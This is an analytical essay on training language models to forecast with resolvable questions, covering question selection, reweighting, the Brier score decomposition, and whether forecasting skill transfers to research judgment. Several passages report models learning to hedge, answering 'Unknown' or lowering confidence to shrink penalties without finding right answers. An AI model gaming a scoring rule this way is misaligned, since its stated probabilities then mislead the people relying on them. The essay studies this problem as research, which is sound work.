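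Choosing seed texts by topic is probably the best correction, because a question writer can start from any text. A trainer who wants more questions about science can supply laboratory announcements or trial registrations. The later checks may still reject most of the resulting questions, because few experiments produce a public answer within three months. If 11% of draft questions about politics passed all checks but only 2% of those about science did, a trainer who wanted 500 questions on each topic would need about 4,500 political drafts and 25,000 scientific ones.

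Quotas are another option. For each test, Karger and colleagues draw about the same number of questions from each of nine sources and spread them across topics where a source covers several. Each test has 1,000 questions, but half are pairs made from the other 500, so an equal share is about 56 single questions per source. This cuts the conflict database's share from half of the set to about 11%. It also raises French weather's share from under 1% to about 10%, because almost all of the 52 available weather questions are included. Quotas make the mix deliberate, but the trainer still has to decide how much of each topic to include.

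### Events that are easy to check

FutureSearch keeps a question only if an AI agent judges it more than 95% likely that another agent could settle it. A person should also be able to find the answer in about ten minutes. A separate agent judges whether ten people who read the question and the source would broadly agree on the answer.

Few questions about causes pass these rules. If a factory closes after a new tariff, ten people can agree that it closed but not on whether the tariff was to blame. They would also disagree about whether a minister handled a strike well. Other questions fail because the data arrives too late. An annual poverty figure may be clear, but if the statistics office publishes it in March, it can't be used for a question that must resolve in December.

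Bosse and colleagues keep some of these topics in the set by replacing vague concepts with measurable indicators. One question is whether any of the main decisions at COP30, the 2025 climate summit, will contain the exact phrase "phase-out of fossil fuels". Another is whether the US weather agency will explicitly classify the hurricane season as above normal. Both have clear answers, but those answers depend partly on how officials write. The presence or absence of the COP30 phrase, for example, wouldn't show whether any country had cut its use of coal.

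Non-events that go unreported are also hard to settle, although the checks don't remove all of them. One FutureSearch question that passed was whether the EU or Italy would finalise funding or publish a tender for an East African extension of the Blue-Raman undersea cable by the end of 2025. OpenForesight excludes these non-events more thoroughly, because each answer must appear in an article about something that happened.

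A trainer could get more questions by relaxing the checks, but many of the added questions would have wrong answers or none at all, since the next grade down on FutureSearch's scale means a success rate of only 50% to 90%. A panel of experts could instead judge questions about causes and quality, at a much higher cost per question. The model would then learn to predict the panel's verdicts, which is useful only to the extent that the panel is right.

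### What reweighting can and cannot fix

If a set contains some questions of a rare kind, the trainer can make each of them count more. This costs nothing to set up, but it makes the training signal noisier. Survey statisticians measure the loss with the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted questions that would give an equally precise average:

(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

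Suppose that 200 of 10,000 questions, or 2%, have long horizons, and the trainer wants them to make up half of the total weight. Each long-horizon question then needs a weight of 49, since 200 × 49 equals the 9,800 short-horizon questions with a weight of 1. The sum of the weights is 19,600 and the sum of their squares is 490,000, so the effective sample size is 19,600²/490,000, or about 780. Smaller adjustments cost much less:

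| Long-horizon share of total weight | Weight per long-horizon question | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| 2% (no reweighting) | 1 | 10,000 |
| 5% | 2.6 | 9,560 |
| 10% | 5.4 | 7,540 |
| 20% | 12.3 | 3,770 |
| 50% | 49 | 780 |

Raising the share from 2% to 10% is therefore reasonable, but raising it to half would make the result depend mostly on 200 outcomes. At that share, a wrong answer to one of those 200 questions would do as much damage as wrong answers to 49 short-horizon questions.

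The calculation also assumes that outcomes are independent, which is optimistic for long horizons because a recession or a change of government can affect many outcomes at once. If the 200 long-horizon outcomes have a correlation of 0.05, they provide as much information about an average as 18 independent outcomes, and the effective sample size in the last row falls from 780 to about 73.

Reweighting can also magnify other faults, such as the bias from questions that resolved early. The trainer should remove those questions before reweighting, even if this leaves no long-horizon questions.

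Reweighting can't make up for kinds of questions that are absent or nearly absent from a set. A set built within an 11-month window has no properly selected two-year questions, and a set limited to questions whose answers people can quickly agree on has almost no questions about disputed causes. To include these, the trainer has to find another source, such as older private records or expert panels.

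## How does the choice of questions change what a model learns?

A model trained on a lopsided mix of questions learns patterns from the common types and applies them to the rare ones. This happens even though a proper scoring rule, in theory, gives it no reason to do so. The rule scores each forecast separately, so the best answer to a two-year question is its true probability whether such questions make up half of the training set or 1%.

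### An ideal learner and a real one

The average training reward weights each type of question by its share of the question set. These shares make no difference to an ideal learner, because it can choose its forecast for each type independently and so maximise the reward for each type separately. The shares matter when one forecast affects another, as in a language model, where the same parameters produce all forecasts. Selecting questions in a way that depends on their outcomes misleads even an ideal learner, because it changes how often the answer is YES within a type.

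Suppose that governments carry out 10% of their announced plans within three months and 60% within two years, and that 95% of the training questions have the three-month deadline and the rest have the two-year one. A model that takes the deadline into account learns to answer 10% and 60%. A model that ignores it learns to answer the average, 12.5%, to every question. Its expected Brier score is only 0.0006 worse than the best possible on the three-month questions, but on the two-year questions it is 0.47 instead of 0.24.

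Training does little to make the model take the deadline into account, because doing so would improve its average score over the whole set by only 0.012, or by 0.0025 if two-year questions made up 1% of the set. With equal numbers of both types, the improvement would be 0.0625. Large models have more than enough parameters to store both answers, so the limiting factor is probably the number of questions and training steps.

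A model can also learn a correction that is right on average and apply it to forecasts that don't need it. The models that Bosse and colleagues tested gave average forecasts of around 40% on questions of which 29% resolved YES. Multiplying the odds by 0.61 turns 40% into 29%. But if a model learns to do this to every forecast, it lowers a well-founded forecast of 80% to 71%.

### Yes-or-no or open-ended questions

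The most direct experiment on the choice of questions compared two formats. Chandak and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 20,000 yes-or-no questions from Manifold, on 20,000 open-ended questions written from Forbes articles, or on 10,000 of each. They tested the results on 207 open-ended questions from the Guardian and on yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. The open-ended score runs from −1 to 1, and higher is better:

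| Training questions | Score on open-ended questions | Result on yes-or-no questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.009 | Starting level |
| 20,000 yes-or-no | 0.004 | Better |
| 20,000 open-ended | 0.086 | No better |
| 10,000 of each | 0.065 | Better |

Training on each question format mainly improved forecasts in that format. The mixture was the best compromise. It achieved 78% of the gain on open-ended questions with half as many open-ended training questions, and it also improved yes-or-no forecasts. Training only on open-ended questions also raised accuracy on those questions by three percentage points, but this could be chance because the test had only 207 of them.

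The two sets differ in topic as well as format. Many Manifold markets also resolve slowly, so the researchers had to go back five years to find 20,000 with enough trading. Qwen3 came out in April 2025, and its training data probably covered many of those outcomes. If so, training on the Manifold questions partly rewarded recall. A cleaner experiment would use one yes-or-no question and one open-ended question from each article.

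Chandak and colleagues put the 2,000 or so yes-or-no questions in their final training set in separate batches, after the open-ended ones, and found this crucial for good yes-or-no forecasts. If they had shuffled the two kinds together, a batch of 256 would have contained about nine yes-or-no questions.

The size of the rewards may explain why. On an open-ended question, an answer with a stated probability of 30% earns 1.51 points if it is right and −0.09 if it is wrong, a gap of 1.6. On a yes-or-no question that resolves NO, a forecast of 40% scores only 0.09 points higher than one of 50%. Nine yes-or-no questions with gaps of that size have little influence on a training step that also includes 247 open-ended ones.

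Even with separate batches, training made the model's yes-or-no forecasts less coherent when it gave probabilities to an event and to its opposite. The average violation on this check rose from 0.043 to 0.063, although it fell on the other nine consistency checks. Open-ended training could be the cause, but nobody has tested this. Most guesses at a name are wrong, so the model learns to state low probabilities, and it may then give too little probability to both "Will A happen?" and "Will A not happen?".

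### Lucky arguments and safe answers

A model that reasons badly can still often get a yes-or-no question right by luck. Scoring its probabilities instead of whether its answers are right reduces this problem but does not remove it. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening. The model writes a careful argument that ends in 70% and a careless one that ends in 90%. If the reward is the negative squared error, the careless argument earns more whenever the event happens (−0.01 against −0.09), so training favours the worse argument 70% of the time.

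The careful argument scores higher in the long run because its advantage is larger when the event does not happen (−0.49 against −0.81). Its average lead is 0.04, and it takes about 84 such questions for that lead to equal two standard errors.

Luck affects the reward less when the model has to name the next prime minister. Suppose a careful argument leads to the right name 30% of the time and a careless one 2% of the time, and the model states a probability of 30% in both cases. The careless argument then earns the higher reward in only 2% of cases, and the careful one leads by two standard errors after about 12 questions.

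Open-ended questions have a different weakness. The model may never find the right answer. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, all eight attempts at a question fail 66% of the time. The rewards then differ only because some wrong answers were more confident than others, so the training step teaches the model to be less confident but not what the right answer was.

A question from the validation set of Chandak and colleagues shows a model that had learned to hedge. The question was which country would face a new 25% US tariff by 30 July 2025, and the answer was India. Before training, the model answered South Korea with 85% probability. Partway through training it lowered that to 60%, and later it gave a different wrong answer with 30%. Its penalty fell from 0.72 to 0.09, although it never named India.

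The model trained on the Brier score alone hedged the most, answering "Unknown" 40% of the time. Suppose seven of eight attempts say "Unknown" with a probability of zero and one gives the right name with a probability of 5%. The right answer earns 0.0975 points and the others earn zero, so training barely reinforces it. Chandak and colleagues award an extra point for a right answer, which raises its reward to 1.0975 and makes the reinforcement 11 times as strong. This bonus matters more when the training questions are harder.

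On yes-or-no questions, predicting the base rate is the equivalent of answering "Unknown". A model that cannot tell which events will happen gets its best expected score by giving every event a probability equal to the share that resolve YES.

### Separating the base rate from insight

A model's Brier score can improve because it has learned the base rate or because it has become better at telling events apart. A formula published by the meteorologist Allan Murphy in 1973 separates the two. Put all questions with the same forecast q into a group, and let f be the share of that group that resolved YES. With b as the base rate of the whole set, and each group counted according to its size,

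Brier score = average of (q − f)² − average of (f − b)² + b(1 − b)

The first term is miscalibration, the gap between the model's forecasts and how often the events happened. The second is discrimination, which is large if events with high forecasts happened much more often than those with low ones. (Statisticians call it resolution, but it is unrelated to resolving a question.) The third depends only on the questions and equals the score of a forecaster who always answers b.

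*Foresight Arena* (2026), a benchmark for AI forecasting agents, sketches the proof. Within a group, the average squared error is (q − f)² + f(1 − f), because the outcomes' deviations from their own average sum to zero. The average of f(1 − f) over all groups equals b(1 − b) minus the average of (f − b)².

As an example, take 100 questions of which 30 resolve YES. The model sorts them into a group of 60, of which six happen, and a group of 40, of which 24 happen:

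| Forecaster | Forecast for the 60 | Forecast for the 40 | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the base rate | 30% | 30% | 0 | 0 | 0.21 |
| Model before training | 40% | 90% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.24 |
| Model after training | 10% | 60% | 0 | 0.06 | 0.15 |

Before training, the model can already tell likely events from unlikely ones, but it does worse than the constant forecast. After training, it does much better than the constant forecast, although its ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones has not changed. Beating the constant forecast therefore shows that a model has this ability, but not that it learned it from the training.

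Ye and colleagues used the decomposition to examine GRPO's division by the standard deviation, and traced the damage mainly to miscalibration. The outcome to which the model assigned the highest probability hardly changed, so measuring accuracy alone would not have revealed most of the problem.

Models without forecasting training often beat a constant forecast only narrowly. In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, Li, Li and Cong (2026) asked six models 3,000 Polymarket questions without giving them any news. On the questions that resolved after June 2025, a constant forecast scored 0.216 (lower is better). Four Claude models scored between 0.183 and 0.192, Qwen2.5-32B scored 0.210 and Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.234. Li and colleagues treat all these questions as having resolved after the models' knowledge cutoffs, but three of the Claude models have cutoffs later than June 2025, one of them in January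 2026. The fourth, Claude Opus 4.1, has a cutoff of March 2025 and still did best, so memory of the outcomes probably does not explain the Claude models' lead.

The scores also varied by topic, with Opus 4.1 scoring 0.123 on weather and 0.205 on sport. The lower weather score may reflect the base rate rather than a better understanding of weather. If only 14% of the weather questions resolved YES, always answering 14% would score 0.12. When a model is compared with a single constant for the whole set, it can appear to tell events apart even if it has only learned one base rate per topic. Comparing it with a separate constant for each topic would avoid this.

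### Mantic's run

One training run started well above the constant. In the Thinking Machines post from March 2026, Mantic trained GPT-OSS-120B on about 10,000 questions of the form "Will [event] occur before [date]?" and tested it on a Metaculus tournament. The score is a rescaled log score, on which always answering 50% earns zero and perfect foresight earns 100:

| Forecaster | Score (higher is better) |
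|---|---|
| Always 18.8%, the share of YES answers in the previous tournament | 22.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B before training | 38.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B after training | 45.8 |

The untrained model was already 16 points ahead of the constant forecast, so learning a single base rate cannot account for the seven points that training added. No other constant would have done much better. The constant's score implies that about 23% of the test questions resolved YES, and always answering 23% would have earned only about 0.6 points more. Better calibration could still account for part of the gain, but Mantic does not publish a decomposition that would show how much.

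The information and tools given to the model also mattered. The seven-point gain came when the model had research summaries and a tool for describing when an event might happen. Without them, training added only three points, and the model never reached the untrained model's score with them. A plausible reason is that a short question alone gives a model little information to tell one event from another.

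The trained model's forecasts also seem to have stayed somewhat independent of other models' forecasts. In the best combination of five forecasts, two came from the trained model and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. If training had only moved its forecasts towards those of the leading models, it would have added little to the combination.

### How much of other gains would a constant match?

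Several training runs by Turtel and colleagues allow the same comparison. The last column shows how much of the improvement in the Brier score a trainer could have had by replacing the untrained model with a constant:

| Questions | Untrained model | Constant | Trained model | Share of the gain matched by the constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Future-as-Label*, generated questions | 0.243 | about 0.204 | 0.198 | about 87% |
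| Supply disruptions | 0.143 | 0.095 | 0.079 | 75% |
| *Future-as-Label*, Metaculus questions | 0.247 | about 0.21 | 0.179 | about 55% |
| Company filings | 0.238 | 0.224 | 0.198 | 35% |
| Hospital notes | 0.199 | 0.200 | 0.145 | None |
| Study of scoring rules | 0.186 | 0.204 | 0.165 to 0.173 | None |

The two constants for *Future-as-Label* are estimates because Turtel and colleagues give no base rates. The models with the largest shares started far behind the constant.

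A model can learn more than the base rate even when the share is high. In the supply-chain study, Turtel and colleagues found clear signs that the model learned the base rate. An automatic check found explicit use of base rates in 9% of its answers before training and 50% afterwards. But the model also got better at ranking cases. Among the 46 cases it considered most likely to be disruptions, the number of real disruptions rose from 6 to 16.

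Some results are impossible to interpret without the base rate, which is the share of questions that resolve YES. In the 2025 study on Polymarket questions, Turtel and colleagues improved a model's Brier score from 0.215 to 0.190 but did not report the base rate or the score of a constant forecast. If the base rate was about 32%, as the scores from Li and colleagues imply for their sample, forecasting that rate on every question would score 0.216, about the same as the model before training. If it was 22%, as in the Polymarket questions that Wang and colleagues collected, a constant forecast would score 0.172, which is better than the trained model.

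### Several forecast dates for one event

A trainer can also change what a model learns by asking about the same event more than once. In *ALPHABET*, Ye and colleagues trained GLM-4.5-Air to research each of their Polymarket events with search tools and forecast it on three to ten dates. For comparison, they trained the same model with only one date per event:

| Training | Forecast-Dojo accuracy | Forecast-Dojo Brier score | FutureX accuracy | FutureX Brier score |
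|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.6% | 0.731 | 51.3% | 0.612 |
| One date per event | 47.2% | 0.668 | 53.2% | 0.540 |
| Several dates per event | 50.5% | 0.626 | 57.9% | 0.528 |

On Forecast-Dojo, using several dates instead of one helped most when the event was still far away. It improved the Brier score (0 to 2, lower is better) by 0.072 for forecasts made more than 14 days before the market closed, but by only 0.017 for those made in the last three days. Letting the model carry notes from one date to the next did not help further.

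Ye and colleagues attribute the improvement to learning from different states of information, but two other differences could contribute. Both runs processed the same number of tasks per training step, so the model with one date trained on each task almost four times as often and had more opportunity to memorise outcomes. The researchers limited the harm from memorisation by choosing the final version of each model on separate validation events. Using several dates also gives more weight to long events, which have more forecast dates, and that alone could improve forecasts made weeks ahead.

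To find out what the model had learned, the researchers saved the articles it found before and after training, then had both versions forecast from each set. With the articles the untrained model found, training improved the Brier score from 0.702 to 0.642. Switching to those the trained model found improved it further, to 0.628. About four fifths of the gain therefore came from getting better at turning evidence into probabilities, and one fifth from finding better evidence.

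Part of the larger share may be simple caution, because training improved the score by 0.035 even when the models saw no articles.

### Market events against news questions

Using several dates also widened the lead of the market events over the 52,183 news questions that Ye and colleagues generated for comparison. On Forecast-Dojo, the Brier scores were 0.626 and 0.765. But the two runs differed in almost every respect:

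| | Market events | News questions |
|---|---|---|
| Training set | 1,028 events, 3,965 tasks | 52,183 questions |
| Evidence | The model's own searches, up to the forecast date | Zero to five fixed passages, more than 30 days older than the resolution date |
| Response | A probability for every listed option | One answer and its probability |
| Attempts per task | 16 | 8 |
| Attempts per update | 1,024 | 8,192 |
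| Learning rate | 0.000001, constant | Up to 0.00001, then falling to zero |
| Questions for choosing the final version | 80 market events | 1,000 news questions |

The tests also favour the market events. Forecast-Dojo's test questions come from Polymarket, like the training events, and almost all of the FutureX questions have listed options. To find out which questions are better for training, researchers would have to train both models with the same tools, response format and settings, and test them on open-ended questions too.

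### Horizons and topics

As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to vary only the horizon or only the topic of the training questions. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel and colleagues mix horizons of days and weeks in each batch and do not compare them. *ALPHABET* breaks down its results by the horizon of the test questions, not the training questions, and half of its training tasks had horizons of eight days or less.

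The closest evidence on topics comes from Chandak and colleagues, who sorted validation questions by newspaper section. Training raised accuracy on world news from 21.7% to 33.3%, but it made no difference on sport and slightly lowered accuracy on football. The researchers call the world news improvement significant, but that section had only 20 questions, so the gain amounts to about two more right answers. Practice with a type of answer didn't reliably help either. Locations made up 20% of the answers in the training set, yet accuracy on "where" questions fell from 47.6% to 45.2%. There were only 14 such questions, so this drop could also be chance.

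To test the effect of question horizon, researchers could train one copy of a model on one-month questions and another on an equal number of six-month questions from the same sources, then test both copies on both horizons. If the two copies' scores on a single question typically differ by 0.1, detecting an average difference of 0.01 takes about 400 independent test questions per horizon. Six-month questions would be harder to find, since few fit between a recent model's training cutoff and the present.

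Mantic's tool makes it possible to ask for long-range forecasts without waiting for long-range outcomes, because the model describes when an event might happen and the program calculates the probability for any deadline. But questions with short deadlines test only the early part of that description. Suppose a model gives a 30% chance that a peace deal is close, with an average wait of one month, and a 70% chance that it is distant, with an average wait of five years. If the chance of a deal stays the same each month within each scenario, the model's forecast is 32% for three months and 53% for two years. If the model instead puts the distant deal ten years away on average, the forecasts are 30% and 43%. Three-month outcomes would hardly distinguish these two descriptions, although their two-year forecasts differ by ten percentage points.

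## Does training on resolvable questions improve judgments that never resolve?

Some questions never resolve, such as whether a factory would have stayed open without a tariff, or whether a laboratory chose the better of two projects. Others, such as how a pension reform will have worked out by 2060, resolve too late to be useful. Training can't directly reward a model for good judgment on either kind. Habits learned on resolvable questions, such as weighing conflicting evidence and admitting doubt, may carry over, but the model may instead learn only what helps it predict near-term events.

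### Calibration on quiz questions

The best evidence that such training improves other judgments comes from OpenForecaster-8B, a model that Chandak and colleagues trained on news questions. They tested it on three benchmarks that don't involve forecasting. SimpleQA asks for facts that models often get wrong, GPQA-Diamond consists of very hard science questions, and MMLU-Pro covers many academic subjects. The model had to answer without looking anything up and state the probability that its answer was right. After the forecasting training, these probabilities matched its accuracy better on all three benchmarks. Chandak and colleagues suggest using them to reduce made-up facts, for example by replacing an answer with "I do not know" when its probability is below 10%.

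The skill did transfer, but it may be little more than stating lower probabilities. Even after training, the model got only a third of the news test questions right, so training likely rewarded low probabilities. Suppose a model gives 80% to every quiz answer and is right 40% of the time, a calibration error of 0.40. If training lowers all its probabilities to 50%, the error falls to 0.10, although the model is no better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. On an easier quiz, where it was right 80% of the time, the same change would raise the error from zero to 0.30.

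Quizzes also involve a different kind of uncertainty, because the answer already exists and the model has to judge whether it has remembered or worked it out correctly. This is useful practice in admitting ignorance, but doing it well is little evidence that the model can judge a ten-year plan.

### Coherence on questions up to 2028

Chandak and colleagues also gave the model the ten consistency checks from Paleka and colleagues, which test whether forecasts on related questions contradict each other. The questions resolve as late as 2028. The paper's main text reports that contradictions fell by 44% when measured by the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecasts, and by 19% when measured against the effect of random noise. The appendix table gives 15% and 4%, which match the averages of its ten rows, so these smaller figures are safer to use.

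| Check | Change in guaranteed profit | Change on the noise measure |
|---|---|---|
| Will A happen? Will B? Will both? | −75% | −42% |
| Will A happen? Will B, which follows from A? | −67% | −39% |
| The same question in other words | −33% | −17% |
| Will A happen? If it does, will B? Will both? | −15% | −2% |
| Will A happen? Will A not happen? | +46% | +37% |
| All ten checks | −15% | −4% |

A habit of stating low probabilities may explain the worse result for an event and its opposite, and it could also explain some of the improvements. Suppose a model gives 80% to A, 70% to B and 40% to both happening. These forecasts contradict each other because the chance of both must be at least 80% + 70% − 100% = 50%. If the model halves all three forecasts, to 40%, 35% and 20%, the contradiction disappears even though the model's grasp of logic hasn't improved.

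The conditional check, in the fourth row, improved only slightly. Paleka and colleagues found that, of their checks, this one was most closely linked to accuracy on questions from forecasting platforms. A coherent forecaster can still be badly wrong, and Chandak and colleagues did not score the long-range forecasts against outcomes.

### Conditional questions

A government that has to choose a policy needs conditional forecasts, such as the chance of a recession if it raises taxes and the chance if it doesn't. Scott Alexander's blog post *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Astral Codex Ten, November 2026) reports that about a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, found that AI models did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The models seemed not to fully understand the concept. The experts Alexander spoke to think AI is still worse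 than the best human forecasters at such questions, but they expect it to improve gradually. The institute is working on a better measurement.

According to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 461*, the British startup Cassi, whose AI leads a Metaculus ranking, is confident in its conditional forecasts and already sells them to institutions. These sales don't show that the forecasts are accurate.

The institute found that skill at ordinary questions doesn't automatically extend to conditional ones. But it compared types of questions, not models with and without forecasting training, so the result doesn't tell us what effect training would have.

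Trainers could also include conditional questions, scoring the forecast if the condition is met and annulling the question if it isn't. Annulling doesn't distort the probabilities, because the forecast covers only cases in which the condition is met. But it wastes questions. If 10% of conditions are met, 10,000 questions yield only about 1,000 outcomes, and questions about policies that no government tries yield none.

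### Causes

Even a perfect conditional forecast can mislead someone who wants to know what a decision would cause. In Alexander's example, the opposition wins an election because the economy is already doing badly. A bad economy the following year is then more likely after an opposition win, even if the new government does no harm.

Suppose the economy is weak before half of all elections. In a weak economy, the opposition wins 80% of the time, and a recession follows 60% of the time whoever wins. In a strong economy, those figures are 20% and 10%. Overall, the chance of a recession is 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 10% = 50% after an opposition win and 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 10% = 20% after a government win. A proper scoring rule rewards a model for giving exactly these two probabilities. But the election result has no effect on the economy, so treating the 30-point gap as an effect would be wrong, however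 many such questions the model had trained on.

One remedy is to ask about more specific situations. If we add to the question that the economy was weak before the election, the answer is 60% for both parties, and the false effect disappears. Ten such yes-or-no factors make 1,024 combinations, too many for human forecasters but manageable for an AI. The method works only if the factors include everything important that influences both the election and the economy. Alexander knows of at least one company trying something similar, but knows of no study showing how well it works.

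The Forecasting Research Institute tests causal forecasts with Freeciv, a free version of the strategy game Civilization. Researchers can load a saved game and play it forward many times, with and without changing a single decision, to see the range of outcomes in each case. The real world is harder to predict than a game, but the differences in forecasting skill across ordinary, conditional and causal questions might be similar in both.

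Randomised experiments offer a test closer to real life, because chance decides who gets the treatment and a weak economy can't influence that. The questions that Claude Opus 5 wrote from economists' pre-registrations are about experiments like these. A trainer could use them to reward causal forecasts, but only for treatments that someone can assign at random, which excludes a change of government.

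### Distant outcomes

Some evidence suggests that forecasting skill extends to slightly longer horizons, though still under a year, at least in people. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026) describes a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues of superforecasters, the most accurate participants in forecasting tournaments. Superforecasters could tell events that would happen from those that wouldn't as reliably 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead.

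The results of Chandak and colleagues don show how training affects AI models' accuracy at longer horizons. Accuracy on their test questions fell gradually from May to August 2025, and the trained model stayed ahead of the untrained one. The models could read news up to a month before each question resolved, so the August questions were further from the training data, but their horizons were no longer.

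When a question won't resolve for decades, researchers can so far only compare forecasts with each other. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026), Alexander asked whether the rate of colds and other respiratory infections in the US would halve by 2040. FutureSearch's system gave a 7% chance after five minutes of research, the startup Preseen's system gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5% to 10%. The agreement is mildly reassuring, but all three could be making the same mistake, as the AI resolvers did when they settled Kalshi questions.

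Another approach is to check forecasts of smaller events on the way to a large one. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, describes a project in which AI systems forecast disasters caused by AI, from the loss of a billion pounds or a thousand lives to the death of a tenth of humanity. The systems put the chance of AI killing about a billion people below 0.5% by 2030 and below 5% by 2050. Forecasts of the smaller disasters can be checked within a few years, and Harford suggests that we may learn something about the larger risks from them. How much we learn depends on whether small and large disasters have similar causes, which the smaller forecasts can't test. Normal Tech's *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* (2026) objects that no such estimate rests on a validated method.

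Forecasting habits that work on most questions can fail on others, such as questions about AI progress. Good forecasters usually start from how often something has happened before and adjust a little for the present case. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander writes that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI every year. In summer 2026, they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, seven famous math problems, by the end of the year, and it has since done so. More accurate predictions came from people who reasoned from broad theories, such as the idea that more computing power reliably produces better models.

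Training on near-term events might strengthen the habit that failed here. In Turtel and colleagues' study of supply disruptions, the model came to use base rates much more often. This is sensible for forecasting next month's furniture index, but over 20 years many more things can happen for the first time. However, some experts see the misses as one large error rather than many because advances in AI are closely related, which would make the misses weaker evidence against the usual method.

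Telling a model to think differently doesn't seem to solve the problem. Experts at the institute told Alexander that if you ask an AI forecaster to assume that AI will advance quickly, it just raises its estimates on all AI questions without working out the consequences.

### Good forecasters, poor judges of research

AI is now roughly level with the best people on ordinary forecasting questions. The Hindustan Times reports that in September 2026 an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest with hundreds of entrants, for the first time, and that other AIs came second and fifth. Wilson found that professional forecasters' lead over the ten best bots shrank from 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025 to 1.25 in spring 2026 and 0.26 that summer. But four of the ten professionals still beat every bot individually.

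These results mostly concern short horizons. Metaculus reports that all 297 scored questions in its spring 2026 tournament resolved between January and May. ForecastBench asks about longer periods too, but Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* points out that the questions resolved so far lean towards the shortest horizons and towards data series. This objection is correct, although Good Judgment has a commercial interest in making it because it sells human forecasts.

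AI models do much worse at judging research proposals. For *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 write proposals for AI safety research and asked experienced researchers to score them from 1 to 5. The researchers discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. The test consists of 92 pairs of proposals on which a researcher felt strongly confident and scored one proposal at least two points higher than the other. Other researchers' scores favoured the same proposal an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose that proposal 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

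With 92 pairs, the standard error is about five percentage points, so a score of 60% is only two standard errors above chance. Almost all the other models also scored within two standard errors of chance. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although they were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents.

Part of the problem may be a specific bias. When both proposals answered the same research question, the models seemed to pay too much attention to how directly each one answered it. Fable 5 got 69% right on 74 pairs in which the proposals answered different questions. If those 74 pairs are among the 92, it got only about four of the other 18 right, which is worse than guessing. A bias like this might be easier to correct than a general lack of judgment.

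Two more studies found weak research judgment in AI models. *IdeaTaste* (2026) gave six models the scientific literature up to 2025 and compared their proposals with the papers that researchers published in 2026. The models covered the right topics but rarely proposed the concrete approaches that researchers pursued. Experts rated the AI proposals and the human papers without knowing which were which, and the AI proposals trailed most on expected success. Normal Tech's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026) reports that agents proposed promising directions in two research projects, then dropped them on the basis of poor data. It covers only two cases, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers.

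Models can forecast elections well and still judge research badly, perhaps because a new research proposal gives them less to look up. Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with Preseen, argues in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, 2026) that judgment matters less in forecasting than he used to think, because an AI can replace much of it with research. For one question, Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic. The models in *TASTE* judged the proposals from their text, and a reader's comment on *TASTE* objects that neither the models nor the researchers had enough resources to form a considered opinion.

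The contrast is weak evidence about the effects of training on resolvable questions, because most of these systems are not known to have had such training. The Hindustan Times describes the successful forecasting bots as general language models with added tools and instructions. Startups replay past events to improve these bots, but this mainly changes the instructions and information the models receive. Mantic has trained a model on outcomes, but nobody has published that model's results on research proposals. Such training could improve Fable 5's judgment of research, but it could equally make no difference.

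A forecasting contest scores answers against what happened, while *TASTE* measures agreement with researchers, who may be wrong about which project would succeed.

### An experiment that would test transfer

No published study appears to have tested directly whether outcome training improves these other kinds of judgment. Researchers could do so by training several copies of one model, with the same number of questions and training steps:

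| Copy | Training | What it means if the forecasting copy does better |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | Resolvable questions with their real outcomes | |
| Untrained | None | Some part of the training helps |
| Shuffled | The same questions, with outcomes swapped at random within each topic and horizon | The model has learned to use evidence, as well as base rates and caution |
| Quiz | Factual questions with the same scoring rule | Forecasting teaches something that quizzes don't |

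The shuffled copy is the most important control. Swapping outcomes within a group keeps the share of YES answers but breaks the link between the evidence and the outcome, so this copy can learn at most the base rate of each group. If its calibration on GPQA-Diamond improved as much as the forecasting copy's, that gain would not require learning to weigh evidence.

The training set would have to leave out whole types of question. A first test could use conditional questions whose conditions were met, and a second could use the results of randomised experiments. For horizons of several years, the researchers would need an older model or private records. In the last test, the copies would choose between research proposals. The copies should all have the same research tools and time, and the researchers should report discrimination separately from calibration, so that general caution isn't mistaken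 for insight.

*TASTE* is too small for the last test. Suppose the forecasting copy gets 65% of the pairs right and the shuffled copy 60%, and exactly one of them is right on 30% of the pairs. The standard deviation of the difference on a single pair is √(0.30 − 0.05²), or about 0.55. With 92 pairs, the standard error is almost six percentage points, which is larger than the five-point difference. It would take about 480 independent pairs for the difference to equal two standard errors.

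A funder could make this test more convincing by carrying out both proposals in some pairs and having reviewers compare the results without knowing which the models preferred. That would replace the researchers' expectations with evidence of what worked, although the reviewers would still have to judge which result was more valuable. For proposals that nobody carries out, expert opinion is the only available standard, and a model with better judgment than the experts would lose points wherever it disagreed with them.
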